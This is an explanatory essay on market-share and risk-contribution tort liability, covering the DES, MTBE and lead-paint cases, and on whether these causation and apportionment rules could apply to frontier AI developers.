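# Market-share and risk-contribution liability for frontier AI developers

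## Causation and the rules for dividing liability

Market-share liability is a rule of American tort law for cases in which many companies sold the same harmful product and nobody can show whose unit harmed a particular victim. Each company pays a fraction of the damage equal to its share of the market. Risk-contribution liability, which came later, bases the fraction on the danger each company created, with market share as only one sign of that danger. Courts developed both rules for older products, chiefly the pregnancy drug DES and lead paint. Whether either rule would suit the companies that build the most powerful AI systems depends on law and economics that long predate AI.

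*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the frontier developers. These companies train foundation models, which are very large mathematical functions fitted to much of the text on the internet and then refined until they can write, program and carry out plans on a computer. A developer can keep a model closed by holding its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on its own servers and selling access through an interface that can log each use. Or it can release the model open-weight, so that anyone can download the weights, alter them and run them unobserved. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used a particular model if that model was open-weight. Open-weight release is therefore riskier and also makes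 the developer harder to identify, which is a problem for any liability rule that depends on identifying the developer responsible.

### What an injured person has to prove

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. The most common tort claim is negligence. The plaintiff, who is the injured person, must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the law gives damages for that kind of injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Frontier developers therefore already owe it, without any statute on AI. If a developer releases a model without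 checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm, the worm's victims have at least an arguable case. They may still lose, because some courts will call the criminal's act unforeseeable.

Strict liability does not require a breach of duty, so the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and rarely add new ones. Products liability, the law of defective goods, combines strict rules with rules close to negligence. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, though a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

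Under either kind of liability, the plaintiff must prove causation. The ordinary test, called but-for causation, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a surgeon who negligently botches an operation on a patient who would have died during it anyway. The surgeon is not liable. The conduct need not be the only cause, or even the main one. According to a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, other causes make no difference so long as the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's wrong.

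In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused her injury. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model later gives someone physically dangerous advice. The victim must show that the missing tests would have changed the model or stopped its release, which is hard to do with a system whose inner workings nobody can trace. The law professor Gabriel Weil takes this as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that judges already require less proof of causation when the negligence is plain. In failure-to-warn cases, for instance, they often presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. But these precedents come from drugs, consumer goods and similar products, and we can only guess how generous judges will be to people hurt by a chatbot. Such a presumption also doesn't help a victim who cannot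 say whose chatbot it was.

That victim has trouble meeting the standard of proof. In a civil case, the plaintiff must prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose that five firms sell the same product, that a unit from one of them does $10 million of damage, and that each firm has a 20% chance of being the source. The victim sues the first firm and loses because 20% falls short of the threshold. She loses against the other four for the same reason. All five firms avoid liability, even though one of them certainly caused the harm.

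Section 28(b) of the American Law Institute's draft makes an exception when the plaintiff sues every party whose wrongful conduct exposed her to the risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, but cannot reasonably prove which. The burden then shifts to each defendant to prove that it did not cause the harm. This would help the victim of the five firms if all five acted wrongfully and she can bring them all to court. If one has dissolved or is outside the court's jurisdiction, she must still prove which firm harmed her.

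Shavell draws out what the 50% threshold does to incentives. A firm that knows it will always fall below the line has no motive to make its product safer. A firm that always stands above the line, at 60% say, pays for every injury, including the four in ten that it did not cause. The alternative is to charge each firm in proportion to the probability that it was the source, and the algebra is short. Let a firm cause a harm of size *h* with probability *p*, and let other sources cause the same harm with probability *c*, never both at once. Once the harm has happened, the chance that the firm was the source is *p*/(*c* + *p*). If the court charges the firm that fraction of *h*, its expected bill is

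(*c* + *p*) × *p*/(*c* + *p*) × *h* = *p* × *h*,

which is exactly the harm it can expect to cause. In the example, let each of the five firms have a 1% chance per year of causing the $10 million loss. A loss then occurs in 5% of years, each firm pays $2 million when it does, and each firm's expected bill is $100,000 a year, where under the ordinary standard of proof it was nothing. The catch is that the court has to know *p*. Market share can stand in for it, but, as Shavell warns, it is a poor stand-in when one firm's product is safer than another's.

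### Dividing one loss among several defendants

When more than one defendant is liable for a loss, liability rules determine how much each pays and who bears the shortfall if one cannot pay. Suppose a court holds A responsible for 50% of a $10 million loss, B for 30% and C for 20%, and C is bankrupt.

Under joint and several liability, the victim may demand the whole $10 million from any of them. She picks A, which pays her in full and then seeks contribution from the others. A recovers $3 million from B and nothing from C, so under the simplest version of the rule it bears $7 million, including C's $2 million share. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. The victim collects $5 million from A and $3 million from B, but does not recover C's $2 million.

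Each defendant's share is the same under several liability as under joint and several liability, but the rules differ in who bears the risk that a defendant is missing or insolvent. The victim bears it under several liability. Joint and several liability shifts it to the solvent defendants and also spares the victim from pursuing each of them separately. The choice matters more as the number of such missing or insolvent defendants grows.

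### How liability changes what a company does

Liability has two purposes, compensation and deterrence. In the standard economic model, a company takes a precaution when it costs less than the expected damages it avoids. If a company would have to pay $1 billion for an accident, it will spend $10 million on a test that lowers the chance of the accident from 3% to 1%, because the test saves it $20 million in expected damages. It will not spend another $10 million to get from 1% to 0.5%, which would save only $5 million, and society would not want it to. Shavell defines the general goal as choosing the level of care *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. Strict liability leads a company to that level because the company bears both costs. Negligence also does so if the court sets the standard of care correctly, because a company that meets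 the standard owes nothing.

Strict liability and negligence differ in their effect on how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, which economists call its activity level, as distinct from its level of care. Even a careful driver runs some risk of hitting a pedestrian on every trip. Strict liability makes him pay for that remaining risk, so he drives only when the trip is worth it, whereas negligence does not, so he drives too much. Weil has applied this point to AI, arguing that the danger of a frontier model may lie in developing it at all, in which case no court could name a precaution that the developer omitted. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model with a large unexplained risk can itself be a failure of reasonable care, and that courts have said the same about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He seems right about the doctrine, but it is much less certain that juries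 would in practice find that a company should not have released its main product.

All of this assumes that the company can pay. A company that cannot is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that judgment-proof parties take too little care and take up too many risky activities, because they can lose no more than they have. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. He also has little reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards $70,000 that he would never have paid.

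A numerical example of Ramakrishnan's carries the problem over to AI. A developer with assets of $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can buy one of three safety regimes. Adding the price of each regime to the expected loss that remains gives these totals:

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer under strict liability |
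|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but the developer chooses the basic one because others bear any harm beyond its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would do better here, since the developer can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, but his figures only partly support this. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer will adopt it, because spending $50 million and facing no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, as they should on these numbers, the developer saves money by staying with the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Shavell had proved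 the general result that as a firm's assets shrink relative to the harm, negligence continues to induce adequate care for longer than strict liability does, but eventually fails too.

### Three problems that look alike

When people say that causation is hard to prove against AI developers, they often mean different problems. One is that nobody knows whose model was involved in the harm. Suppose thieves empty a bank account with the help of an AI model, any of five models could have done the job, and the evidence does not show which one they used. Exactly one developer was the source, and the others had nothing to do with this victim. The California Supreme Court adopted market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) to address only this problem.

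Sometimes several developers are known to have contributed to a single harm. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in a hospital's software with one company's model, writes the attack code with another's, and needed both to succeed. Each model was a but-for cause, and each developer is liable if it was negligent. The remaining questions are how large each developer's share is and whether liability is joint and several or only several. If each contribution would have been enough alone, like two fires that reach a house together, the but-for test, read literally, clears both developers. Section 27 of the Restatement instead treats each contribution as a cause, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) explains. Some courts used to handle cases with several causes by asking whether the defendant's act was a "substantial factor", but Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts has returned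 to the but-for test for most of them.

If two companies acting separately split the damages for a shared harm under strict liability, neither bears the full cost of its carelessness. A company that pays half will refuse a $6 million precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm, because the precaution saves it only $5 million. In Shavell's model, a negligence rule avoids this problem because a company that is careless while the other is careful pays all the damages.

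The remaining difficulty arises when everyone agrees whose model the attacker used, but the developer argues that, had it held the model back, a competitor would have released an equivalent within weeks and the attack would have gone ahead. Shavell defines causation by comparing the harm that followed an action with the harm that would have followed some reference action, so the answer depends on which reference the court chooses. The developer caused the attack if the court removes only the developer's release, but at most hastened it if the court also assumes that the competitor would have stepped in. Section 27 does not settle the choice, because it applies to acts that occurred, and the competitor's release is hypothetical.

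A court has good reason to be wary of the excuse that another developer would have caused the same harm anyway, because in a close race every developer could use it and all of them would escape liability. But one company's restraint may achieve little if others press on. This is a serious concern about incentives, and market share cannot resolve it, because a company's 30% of sales is no evidence of what the sellers of the other 70% would have done in its absence.

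## Market-share liability in the DES drug cases

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. From 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell it to prevent miscarriages. Page (2019), in *Write This Down*, estimates that up to six million women took the drug and up to three million of their daughters were exposed to it in the womb. In 1971 the physician Arthur Herbst published the first report linking it to clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a fast-spreading cancer of the vagina and cervix that appeared in the daughters at least ten or twelve years after exposure. Within a year the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing DES during pregnancy. Perhaps one to four in a thousand of the daughters developed the cancer, but many more had adenosis, an abnormal growth that can turn cancerous and needs a painful examination twice a year.

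Most of these women could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. No company held a patent on DES, and about 200 companies made it from the same formula. Doctors usually prescribed it by its generic name, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand was in stock. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers and kept no records of patients. By the time a daughter fell ill, the prescription was a generation old. She could show that DES had harmed her and that its makers had sold it without proper tests or warnings, but she could not prove, as the law ordinarily required, that a particular company's pills had caused her injury. Nearly all the early lawsuits failed for this reason.

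### The California decision

Judith Sindell had surgery for a malignant bladder tumour and suffered from adenosis, and she blamed the DES that her mother had taken. She sued eleven drug companies for $1 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The trial court dismissed her claim because she could not identify which company had made the DES her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California revived the claim, by four votes to three, against the five companies still in the case. The majority first decided that no existing exception to the causation requirement would help her.

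Her main argument relied on alternative liability, which the same court had adopted in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two quail hunters had carelessly fired towards a companion at about the same time, and pellets from one of the guns hit him in the eye. Each man had a 50% chance of having hit him, so neither would have been liable under the ordinary standard of proof. The court instead required each to prove that his shot had not caused the injury, and held both jointly and severally liable when neither could. Section 28(b) of the American Law Institute's draft restates this rule.

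The drug companies replied that the burden of proof should shift only when defendants know more than the plaintiff about what happened, and they knew no more than Sindell about whose pills her mother had taken. Page gives this as a reason why courts refused to apply alternative liability to DES, but the Supreme Court of California rejected the argument because the two hunters had not known whose shot it was either. The court declined to apply alternative liability because both hunters had been defendants, so one of them was certainly responsible, while Sindell had only five defendants out of about 200 possible makers. If each maker was equally likely to be the source, the chance that one of the five had harmed her was 2.5%.

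She also argued that the companies were liable under the doctrine of concerted action. Under this doctrine, everyone who joins a common plan to commit a wrong is liable for the result, as when drivers race on a public road and one hits another car. The companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but the court saw this as ordinary imitation between competitors. They used the same formula because federal law required it. Nothing suggested that they had agreed, even tacitly, to skimp on tests or warnings, and if imitation were enough, almost any manufacturer would be liable for the defective products of its whole industry.

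A newer theory, enterprise liability, came from a federal case about blasting caps, *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont de Nemours* (1972). Thirteen children hurt in twelve explosions sued six companies that made up nearly the entire American industry. All six sold caps without individual warnings and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The federal court reasoned that the companies jointly controlled the risk. If the children showed that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that it had not. The California judges would not extend this theory to 200 drug companies that had no such arrangement with a trade association. They also thought it unfair for a company to become liable for other companies' pills by following industry standards that the FDA had largely set.

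The majority then measured the odds by counting pills instead of companies. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was a 90% chance that one of them had made the pills that harmed her, and the majority thought it less unjust to put the burden of proof on them.

Under the court's rule, a daughter must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each defendant can then try to prove that it could not have made the pills her mother took, which is called exculpation. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born. A defendant that cannot exculpate itself pays a percentage of the judgment equal to its market share. It may also bring other makers into the case.

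The majority reasoned that, as between an innocent victim and careless manufacturers, the manufacturers should bear the loss. It accepted that they had not destroyed any evidence, but said the evidence was missing in large part because they had sold a drug whose effects took years to appear. It added that the manufacturers could insure against the cost and spread it among their customers, and that they were in the best position to discover the danger.

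A further argument, from a 1978 article by a law student, Naomi Sheiner, was that each company would pay for roughly the amount of harm it caused. Suppose that 100 daughters each lose $1 million and that one company sold a fifth of the DES. If every daughter could identify the company that made the DES her mother took, this company would be the defendant in about 20 cases and pay about $20 million. Under market-share liability it pays $200,000 in each of the 100 cases, again $20 million in total. This is the proportional rule that Shavell analysed, with market share used as an estimate of the probability that the company was the source. It works only if DES is fungible, meaning that a pill carries the same danger whoever made it.

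The court did not define a substantial share. Sheiner had proposed 75% to 80%, which the majority thought was more than necessary. Five years later, in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons*, the Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer's 10% share of national sales was not enough.

Justice Richardson, joined by two other justices, dissented in *Sindell*. Although the majority said it had only shifted the burden of proof, he argued that plaintiffs would now always win on causation, because everyone knew the companies could seldom meet that burden. He objected that a company with a small market share would have to pay even though it very probably had not harmed the plaintiff. He also pointed out that an accident victim who knows who hurt her recovers nothing if that person is bankrupt, while a DES plaintiff who could not identify the manufacturer could now choose among wealthy defendants.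 He feared that companies would hold back useful drugs, and he wanted the legislature to decide the matter, perhaps by creating a compensation fund financed by a tax on manufacturers.

One of his objections was that if only some of the makers could be sued in California, they would end up paying 100% of the damages although they had sold less than 100% of the DES. The majority did not say whether he was right, and courts in other states soon had to decide the same point.

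### Who pays under each version of the rule

Suppose a daughter has lost $1 million. Company A sold 40% of the DES in the country, B sold 30%, C sold 20% and D sold 10%. C dissolved years ago. D can prove that it did not make her mother's pills, because her mother remembers red capsules and D made only white tablets. Under ordinary but-for causation, the daughter recovers nothing, because even with D ruled out, the chance that A, the most likely source, made the pills is only 40/90, or 44%.

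The Supreme Court of California settled the state's version of market-share liability in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), which governed at least 69 DES lawsuits. A typical complaint named 170 or more companies. The plaintiffs wanted joint and several liability, but the judges unanimously chose several liability because otherwise a company with a tiny share might have to pay an entire judgment simply because it had the money. In the example, A pays $400,000, B pays $300,000, and the daughter does not recover the remaining $300,000.

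The plaintiffs also proposed a compromise: inflating the shares of the companies in court until they added up to 100%. A would then pay 40/70 of the loss, about $571,000, and B would pay the other $429,000. The Supreme Court of California called the idea ingenious and less unjust than joint liability, but rejected it because A and B would still be paying for C's pills. This ruling resolved Richardson's objection about the amounts. The court also barred fraud claims under the market-share rule, since fraud depends on what a particular company knew and intended, which sales figures cannot prove.

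In the example, the daughter loses $200,000 because C no longer exists and another $100,000 because D has exculpated itself. The loss from D's exculpation is harder to defend. Once D is ruled out, the pills must have come from A, B or C, and the chance that A made them rises from 40% to 44%. A court could account for this by excluding D's sales from the market. A would then pay about $444,000 and B about $333,000, and the daughter would lose only C's share, about $222,000. The wording of *Sindell* seems to permit this, because it refers to the DES that the plaintiff's mother might have taken.

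The New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). The appeal was one of a few that stood for nearly 500 similar cases in the state, and the judges wanted a rule they could apply to all of them without a separate investigation each time. They therefore measured each company's share of the national market. They also refused to excuse any company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy, even if it could prove that a particular plaintiff's mother had not taken its pills. They reasoned that a company was liable for the risk it had created for the public at large, and that its pills had missed this plaintiff only by luck. In the example, A pays $400,000, B pays $300,000 and D pays $100,000. The daughter loses the remaining $200,000, because New York too chose several liability and refused to increase the companies' shares to cover the shortfall.

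There is an arithmetical reason to charge D, though many people will think it unfair. Suppose again that 100 daughters each lose $1 million. D made the pills in ten of these cases, so it caused $10 million of harm, and if it pays 10% in every case, it pays exactly that amount. Now suppose D can prove that it did not make the pills in 50 of the other 90 cases. If it still pays only 10% in the remaining 50, it pays $5 million, half the cost of the harm it caused. The New York Court of Appeals called this a windfall. A court that allows exculpation can correct the error by raising D's share in the remaining cases to 20%, since D made the pills in ten of those 50. But it must then work out new shares for each group of plaintiffs, which the New York court was trying to avoid.

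A national market also has a drawback. The Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter, reported at the time that the judges conceded a company's payments would probably not match the injuries its DES had caused in New York. A company that sold mostly in the West would pay too much in New York. These errors would cancel out only if other states adopted the same rule, but most courts that accepted market-share liability preferred the narrowest market the evidence allowed, down to a single pharmacy.

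Page argues for using the national market with an example of two pharmacies. Company A supplied 90% of the DES at the first and 10% at the second, and company B supplied the rest. One customer's daughter at each pharmacy falls ill, with equal losses. The first pharmacy kept good records, but the second has burned down, so the court presumes that the two companies supplied it equally. A therefore pays 90% of one loss and 50% of the other, or 70% of the total, although it supplied half the pills. The example shows that incomplete records can distort local shares, but not that local markets are wrong in principle, because with complete records A would have paid 90% and 10%, or half the total. But the records in DES cases were decades old, and a single national table needed far fewer of them. After *Hymowitz*, New York lawyers built such a table and used it to calculate awards.

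Washington already had another way to deal with missing records, from *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984). As Page describes the rule, defendants may exculpate themselves, and the court presumes that the remaining ones have equal market shares that add up to 100%. A company that proves its actual share pays only that share, and the presumed shares of the others rise to keep the total at 100%. In the example, D drops out, and A and B start at $500,000 each. If A proves that it had 40% of the market, it pays $400,000 and B pays $600,000. If B then proves that it had 30%, it pays $300,000 and the daughter does not recover the remaining $300,000.

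| Version of the rule | A (40%) | B (30%) | D (10%) | Loss left with the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but-for causation | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| California, several liability | $400,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Inflated shares, which California refused | $571,000 | $429,000 | $0 | $0 |
| New York, national market without exculpation | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
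| Washington, neither A nor B proves its share | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Washington, only A proves its share | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Washington, A and B both prove their shares | $400,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

B's DES sales are the same in every case, but it pays between $300,000 and $600,000 under the different market-share rules. It pays the most when A has kept better records than B. Washington's rule thus gives every manufacturer a reason to keep its sales figures, and it compensates the daughter in full when they have not done so. But it does not guarantee full compensation, since she recovers the least under this rule when every manufacturer has good evidence. She also recovers $100,000 less in California than in New York, because D avoids paying that amount through exculpation.

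States also disagreed about how many companies a plaintiff had to sue. Wisconsin, in *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), let her begin with one.

### Why other courts refused the rule

Many states adopted none of these versions. Geistfeld's *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* cites a 2005 count in which at most twenty jurisdictions had decided the question and nine of them had rejected the rule.

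Illinois was one of the nine. In *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1990), its supreme court treated causation as a fundamental principle of tort law. It surveyed the other decisions rejecting market-share liability and found that the judges generally regarded it as a radical departure from that principle. It also doubted that anyone could calculate market shares, since sales figures from the 1940s and 1950s were scarce and unreliable. The court wrote, in a passage Page quotes, that trying to do so would "imprudently bog down the judiciary in an almost futile endeavor."

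Courts in other states rejected market-share liability for similar reasons. Missouri's supreme court saw too little reason to abandon the link between a defendant's wrong and the plaintiff's injury, and it worried that the rule would discourage drug research. Iowa's judges thought that only the legislature could make a company pay for harm it might not have caused. Federal courts applying South Carolina and South Dakota law would not assume that those states accepted the rule. The Ohio and Georgia legislatures later banned it.

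Geistfeld thinks the objection about causation is too broad because it would also rule out liability in *Summers v. Tice*. Almost every state accepts that case, although neither hunter was more likely than not to have fired the shot. The victim proved that the two hunters, as a group, had caused his injury. A DES daughter who sues the makers of most of the pills can prove the same about her defendants, and limiting each company's liability to its market share keeps it from paying the other companies' shares. On this view, the rule compensates her for an injury that the group caused, not merely for having been put at risk, as many scholars had supposed.

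This is a good answer to courts that accepted *Summers* but rejected market-share liability in principle. It does not work in Oregon, whose supreme court rejected both. It also does little to support New York's version, which holds a company liable even when the evidence shows it could not have been the source. And it does not address the practical objection raised in Illinois, that even a court that accepts the principle needs to know how much each company sold.

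### Polluted groundwater in New Hampshire

Sales figures were much better in New Hampshire's lawsuit over MTBE, a chemical that oil companies added to gasoline to make it burn more cleanly. MTBE dissolves easily in water, so a leak from a storage tank can spread a long way underground. The state sued oil companies for the cost of finding and cleaning up MTBE across the state. It could not trace the pollution in a given well to a particular company because gasoline from different refiners mixes in pipelines and tanks.

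The other companies settled, and ExxonMobil went to trial. In 2013 a jury put the total damages at about $816.8 million and ExxonMobil's share of the market at 28.94%. It awarded the state that share of the damages, about $236.4 million, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld the award in *State v. Exxon Mobil Corp.* (2015).

Having a whole state as the plaintiff removes much of the difficulty about causation. A company that sold 10% of the DES had probably not harmed any given daughter, and Sheiner argued only that, over many lawsuits, its payments would match the harm it had caused. ExxonMobil supplied more than a quarter of New Hampshire's gasoline, so it had almost certainly polluted some of the state's groundwater. The only real doubt was how much, and the averaging took place within a single case. Market share was still an approximation, because it assumed that ExxonMobil's gasoline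 contained about as much MTBE as its competitors' and leaked about as often.

### A model statute

Page proposes that state legislatures enact the rule, so that victims of the next such product don't have to wait while courts repeat these arguments. His model statute applies only when several companies make a product whose units are all physically or chemically identical and the plaintiff cannot identify who made the unit that harmed her. She must state that she has made a diligent effort to identify the maker. Without this requirement, a plaintiff who knew that her pills came from a bankrupt company would have a reason to hide this and sue the rest of the industry.

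The statute adopts New York's choices on the main questions. It uses the national market and does not allow exculpation, although a company can leave the case by showing it was not selling the product at the relevant time. Liability is several, so in the example A, B and D would again pay $800,000 in total. Page defends this by arguing that a company's share already measures its responsibility, and that charging it more would make it pay for what others sold. The statute also rules out punitive damages, which courts use to punish a particular company for its conduct towards a particular victim.

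Under other provisions, the plaintiff has three years to sue from the date she discovered her injury or reasonably should have discovered it. The usual cut-off that runs from the date of sale does not apply, because it could expire before a slow-acting product makes anyone ill.

The statute also drops the requirement of a substantial share. The plaintiff has to name only one manufacturer, which may then bring in the others. Page expects that manufacturer to do so to reduce its own liability, but this doesn't fit well with the rest of the statute. If the daughter in the example sues only A, A owes $400,000 whether or not B and D join the case. A might want them in the case to share the legal costs or to help establish the size of the market, but it would not save anything on the judgment. To collect the other $400,000, the daughter would be wise to sue B and D herself.

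## Risk-contribution liability and products that differ in danger

A manufacturer sued on its own has much more to gain by bringing other companies into the case in Wisconsin than under Page's statute. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984) that a DES daughter could sue a single manufacturer and recover all her damages from it. If the daughter in the earlier example sued only company A, it would owe her $1 million instead of $400,000. A company in that position will look hard for others to share the damages, and the judges thought it would know better than the plaintiff where to find them.

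Therese Collins was seventeen when surgeons removed her uterus and part of her vagina because of cancer. Her mother had taken DES while pregnant but remembered only a small white pill, and at least 120 companies were selling the drug in the dose she took. The judges agreed with California that the manufacturers should bear the cost, but they would not divide it by market share. Many companies had no usable records, some no longer existed, and there were no accurate national figures. The judges thought it would be nearly impossible to work out the shares fairly, and that a second trial to attempt it would waste the courts' time.

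They gave the job to the jury instead. Wisconsin juries already assigned percentages of fault in ordinary accident cases, under a doctrine called comparative negligence. In a DES case, the jury could consider:

- whether the company had tested DES for safety and effectiveness in pregnancy;
- how large a part it had played in getting FDA approval;
- how large its share of the relevant market was;
- whether it had led the way in making or selling the drug, or followed others;
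- whether it had warned of the dangers;
- whether it had gone on selling after it knew, or should have known, of them;
- whether it had done anything to reduce the risk to the public.

The judges attached no weights to these factors and let trial courts add others. Some of the factors concern how dangerous a company's product was, and others concern how much the company was to blame. A warning makes a drug less dangerous, but leading the campaign for FDA approval did not make a company's own pills more harmful than anyone else's. Two companies that sold equal amounts of the same pill could therefore pay different amounts. This gives up the main attraction of Sheiner's argument, that over many cases each company would pay for about as much harm as it had caused. But it lets the jury charge a careful company less than a reckless one, which the jury cannot do by looking at sales alone.

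The jury's percentages also add up to 100% among the companies it finds liable, so those companies cover the shares of any that are missing. The same opinion criticised *Sindell* for seeming to allow inflated market shares, because a company's market share was supposed to approximate the probability that it had made the pills, and an inflated share no longer does. That criticism doesn't apply to Wisconsin's percentages, which measured relative fault rather than probability.

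The phrase "risk contribution" came from law professor Glen Robinson, who argued in 1982 that creating an unreasonable risk should be enough for liability and that each company should pay according to the size of the risk it created. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted only part of this. It still required that the defendant "reasonably could have contributed in some way to the actual injury", so a company could avoid liability by proving that its DES could not have reached the plaintiff's mother. Waiting for an injury before allowing a lawsuit also has a practical advantage. In an example of Geistfeld's, a product injures one person in 10,000. Compensating everyone exposed to it could produce 10,000 claims instead of one, and the injured person would receive no more than the others.

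### Lead paint and the meaning of "fungible"

*Collins* remained a rule about DES for two decades. In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted four to two to extend risk-contribution liability to white lead carbonate, the main pigment in old lead paint. Steven Thomas, a boy from Milwaukee, had sued seven companies that had made the pigment or taken over businesses that did. He said that he had swallowed the paint as a toddler, in houses built in 1900 and 1905, and that it had permanently damaged his mind, but he could not show whose pigment was on the walls. The companies argued that *Collins* was for victims who would otherwise get nothing, whereas Thomas had already collected about $324,000 from his landlords' insurers. The majority answered that the landlords' neglect of the paint and the manufacturers' sale of a poison were separate wrongs.

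To win his negligence claim, Thomas had to prove that he had ingested white lead carbonate, that it had injured him, that the defendants had made or marketed it while the houses stood, and that they had breached a duty to him by doing so. Each company could then try to prove that it had not sold the pigment in the area or during that period. A company that could not prove this because the records no longer existed could still be held liable.

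The rule thus relaxed only the proof of who had made the pigment. Thomas still had to prove by the ordinary standard that the pigment had harmed him, which was harder than in a DES case. DES causes a rare cancer, but a child can have learning difficulties for many reasons, and lead also gets into food, water and soil. Thomas lost in 2007, although Justice Prosser had predicted in dissent that plaintiffs would find it almost impossible to lose. The Milwaukee jury found that Thomas had ingested white lead carbonate but that it had not injured him.

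The companies' other main objection was that white lead carbonate was not fungible, since it came in three chemical formulas. On this question, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the law professor Allen Rostron, who had complained in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004) that judges were obsessed with fungibility but had never properly explained it. He distinguished three meanings. Products can be functionally interchangeable, so a buyer can use one in place of another; physically indistinguishable, like two brands of cola poured out of their cans; or uniform in risk, so every unit is equally dangerous.

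The products' interchangeability and physical likeness help explain why a victim cannot identify the manufacturer, but charging manufacturers in proportion to their sales is fair only if every unit sold carries the same risk. Whether it does depends on the unit used. Every milligram of DES was equally dangerous, but the pills came in different doses, so a company that sold strong pills created more danger per pill than one that sold weak ones.

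The majority decided that white lead carbonate was fungible in all three senses, at least for the purpose of allowing a trial, because judges at that stage must read the evidence in the plaintiff's favour. All of it gave paint its covering power, and the differences in particle size and shape were microscopic. A toxicologist, Paul Mushak, testified for Thomas that a child's body absorbs the lead in much the same way whatever the formula, though the companies' medical expert disagreed.

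Justice Wilcox, in the other dissent, pointed out that children swallow paint, not pure pigment. Paint companies and individual painters decided how much pigment to use, and he cited a New York case, *Brenner v. American Cyanamid* (1999), in which some paints contained 10% lead pigment and others 50%. If a common harmful ingredient was enough to make products fungible, he argued, the victim of a shooting could sue every steel company. He was right that one can of paint might be several times as dangerous as another. But this objection is stronger against market-share liability than against Wisconsin's rule, because a Wisconsin jury can assign a lower percentage to a company whose product was less dangerous. The majority did not say how a jury would do so for white lead, since none of the parties had raised the question.

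The dissenters' complaint about time is harder to answer. Lead paint was on sale for nearly eighty years while the houses stood. One house had eighteen layers of paint, sixteen of them containing lead, and nobody knew when the layer that Thomas swallowed had been applied. DuPont had made white lead carbonate for only seven years, from 1917 to 1924, and Sherwin-Williams for 37. A DES manufacturer could escape liability by showing that it had sold none of the drug during the pregnancy in question. DuPont could not escape by proving when it had made the pigment, because it could not also show that the paint came from outside those years.

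The majority replied that the manufacturers were asking to be excused because their misconduct had gone on for so long. That is a fair reply to a company that sold white lead for forty years, but it has little force against DuPont. A jury could assign DuPont a small percentage of the liability, but only if other companies were in court to take the rest. The majority admitted that some innocent defendants might have to pay, and it put off deciding whether this would violate their constitutional right to due process. That question came up again in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin.

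### How Wisconsin narrowed the rule

In 2011 the Wisconsin Legislature restricted risk-contribution liability in a statute whose findings mention *Collins*. A plaintiff who cannot identify the manufacturer must now show that she has no other way to obtain redress from anyone, and that only a product chemically identical to the one she blames could have caused her injury. She must also sue the manufacturers of at least 80% of that product sold in the state during the relevant period. A company that stopped making the product more than 25 years before her claim arose is not liable. These conditions closely match the objections in *Thomas* about the landlords' payments, the differing formulas, the absent companies and the long period of sales. It seems unlikely that any lead-paint plaintiff could meet them.

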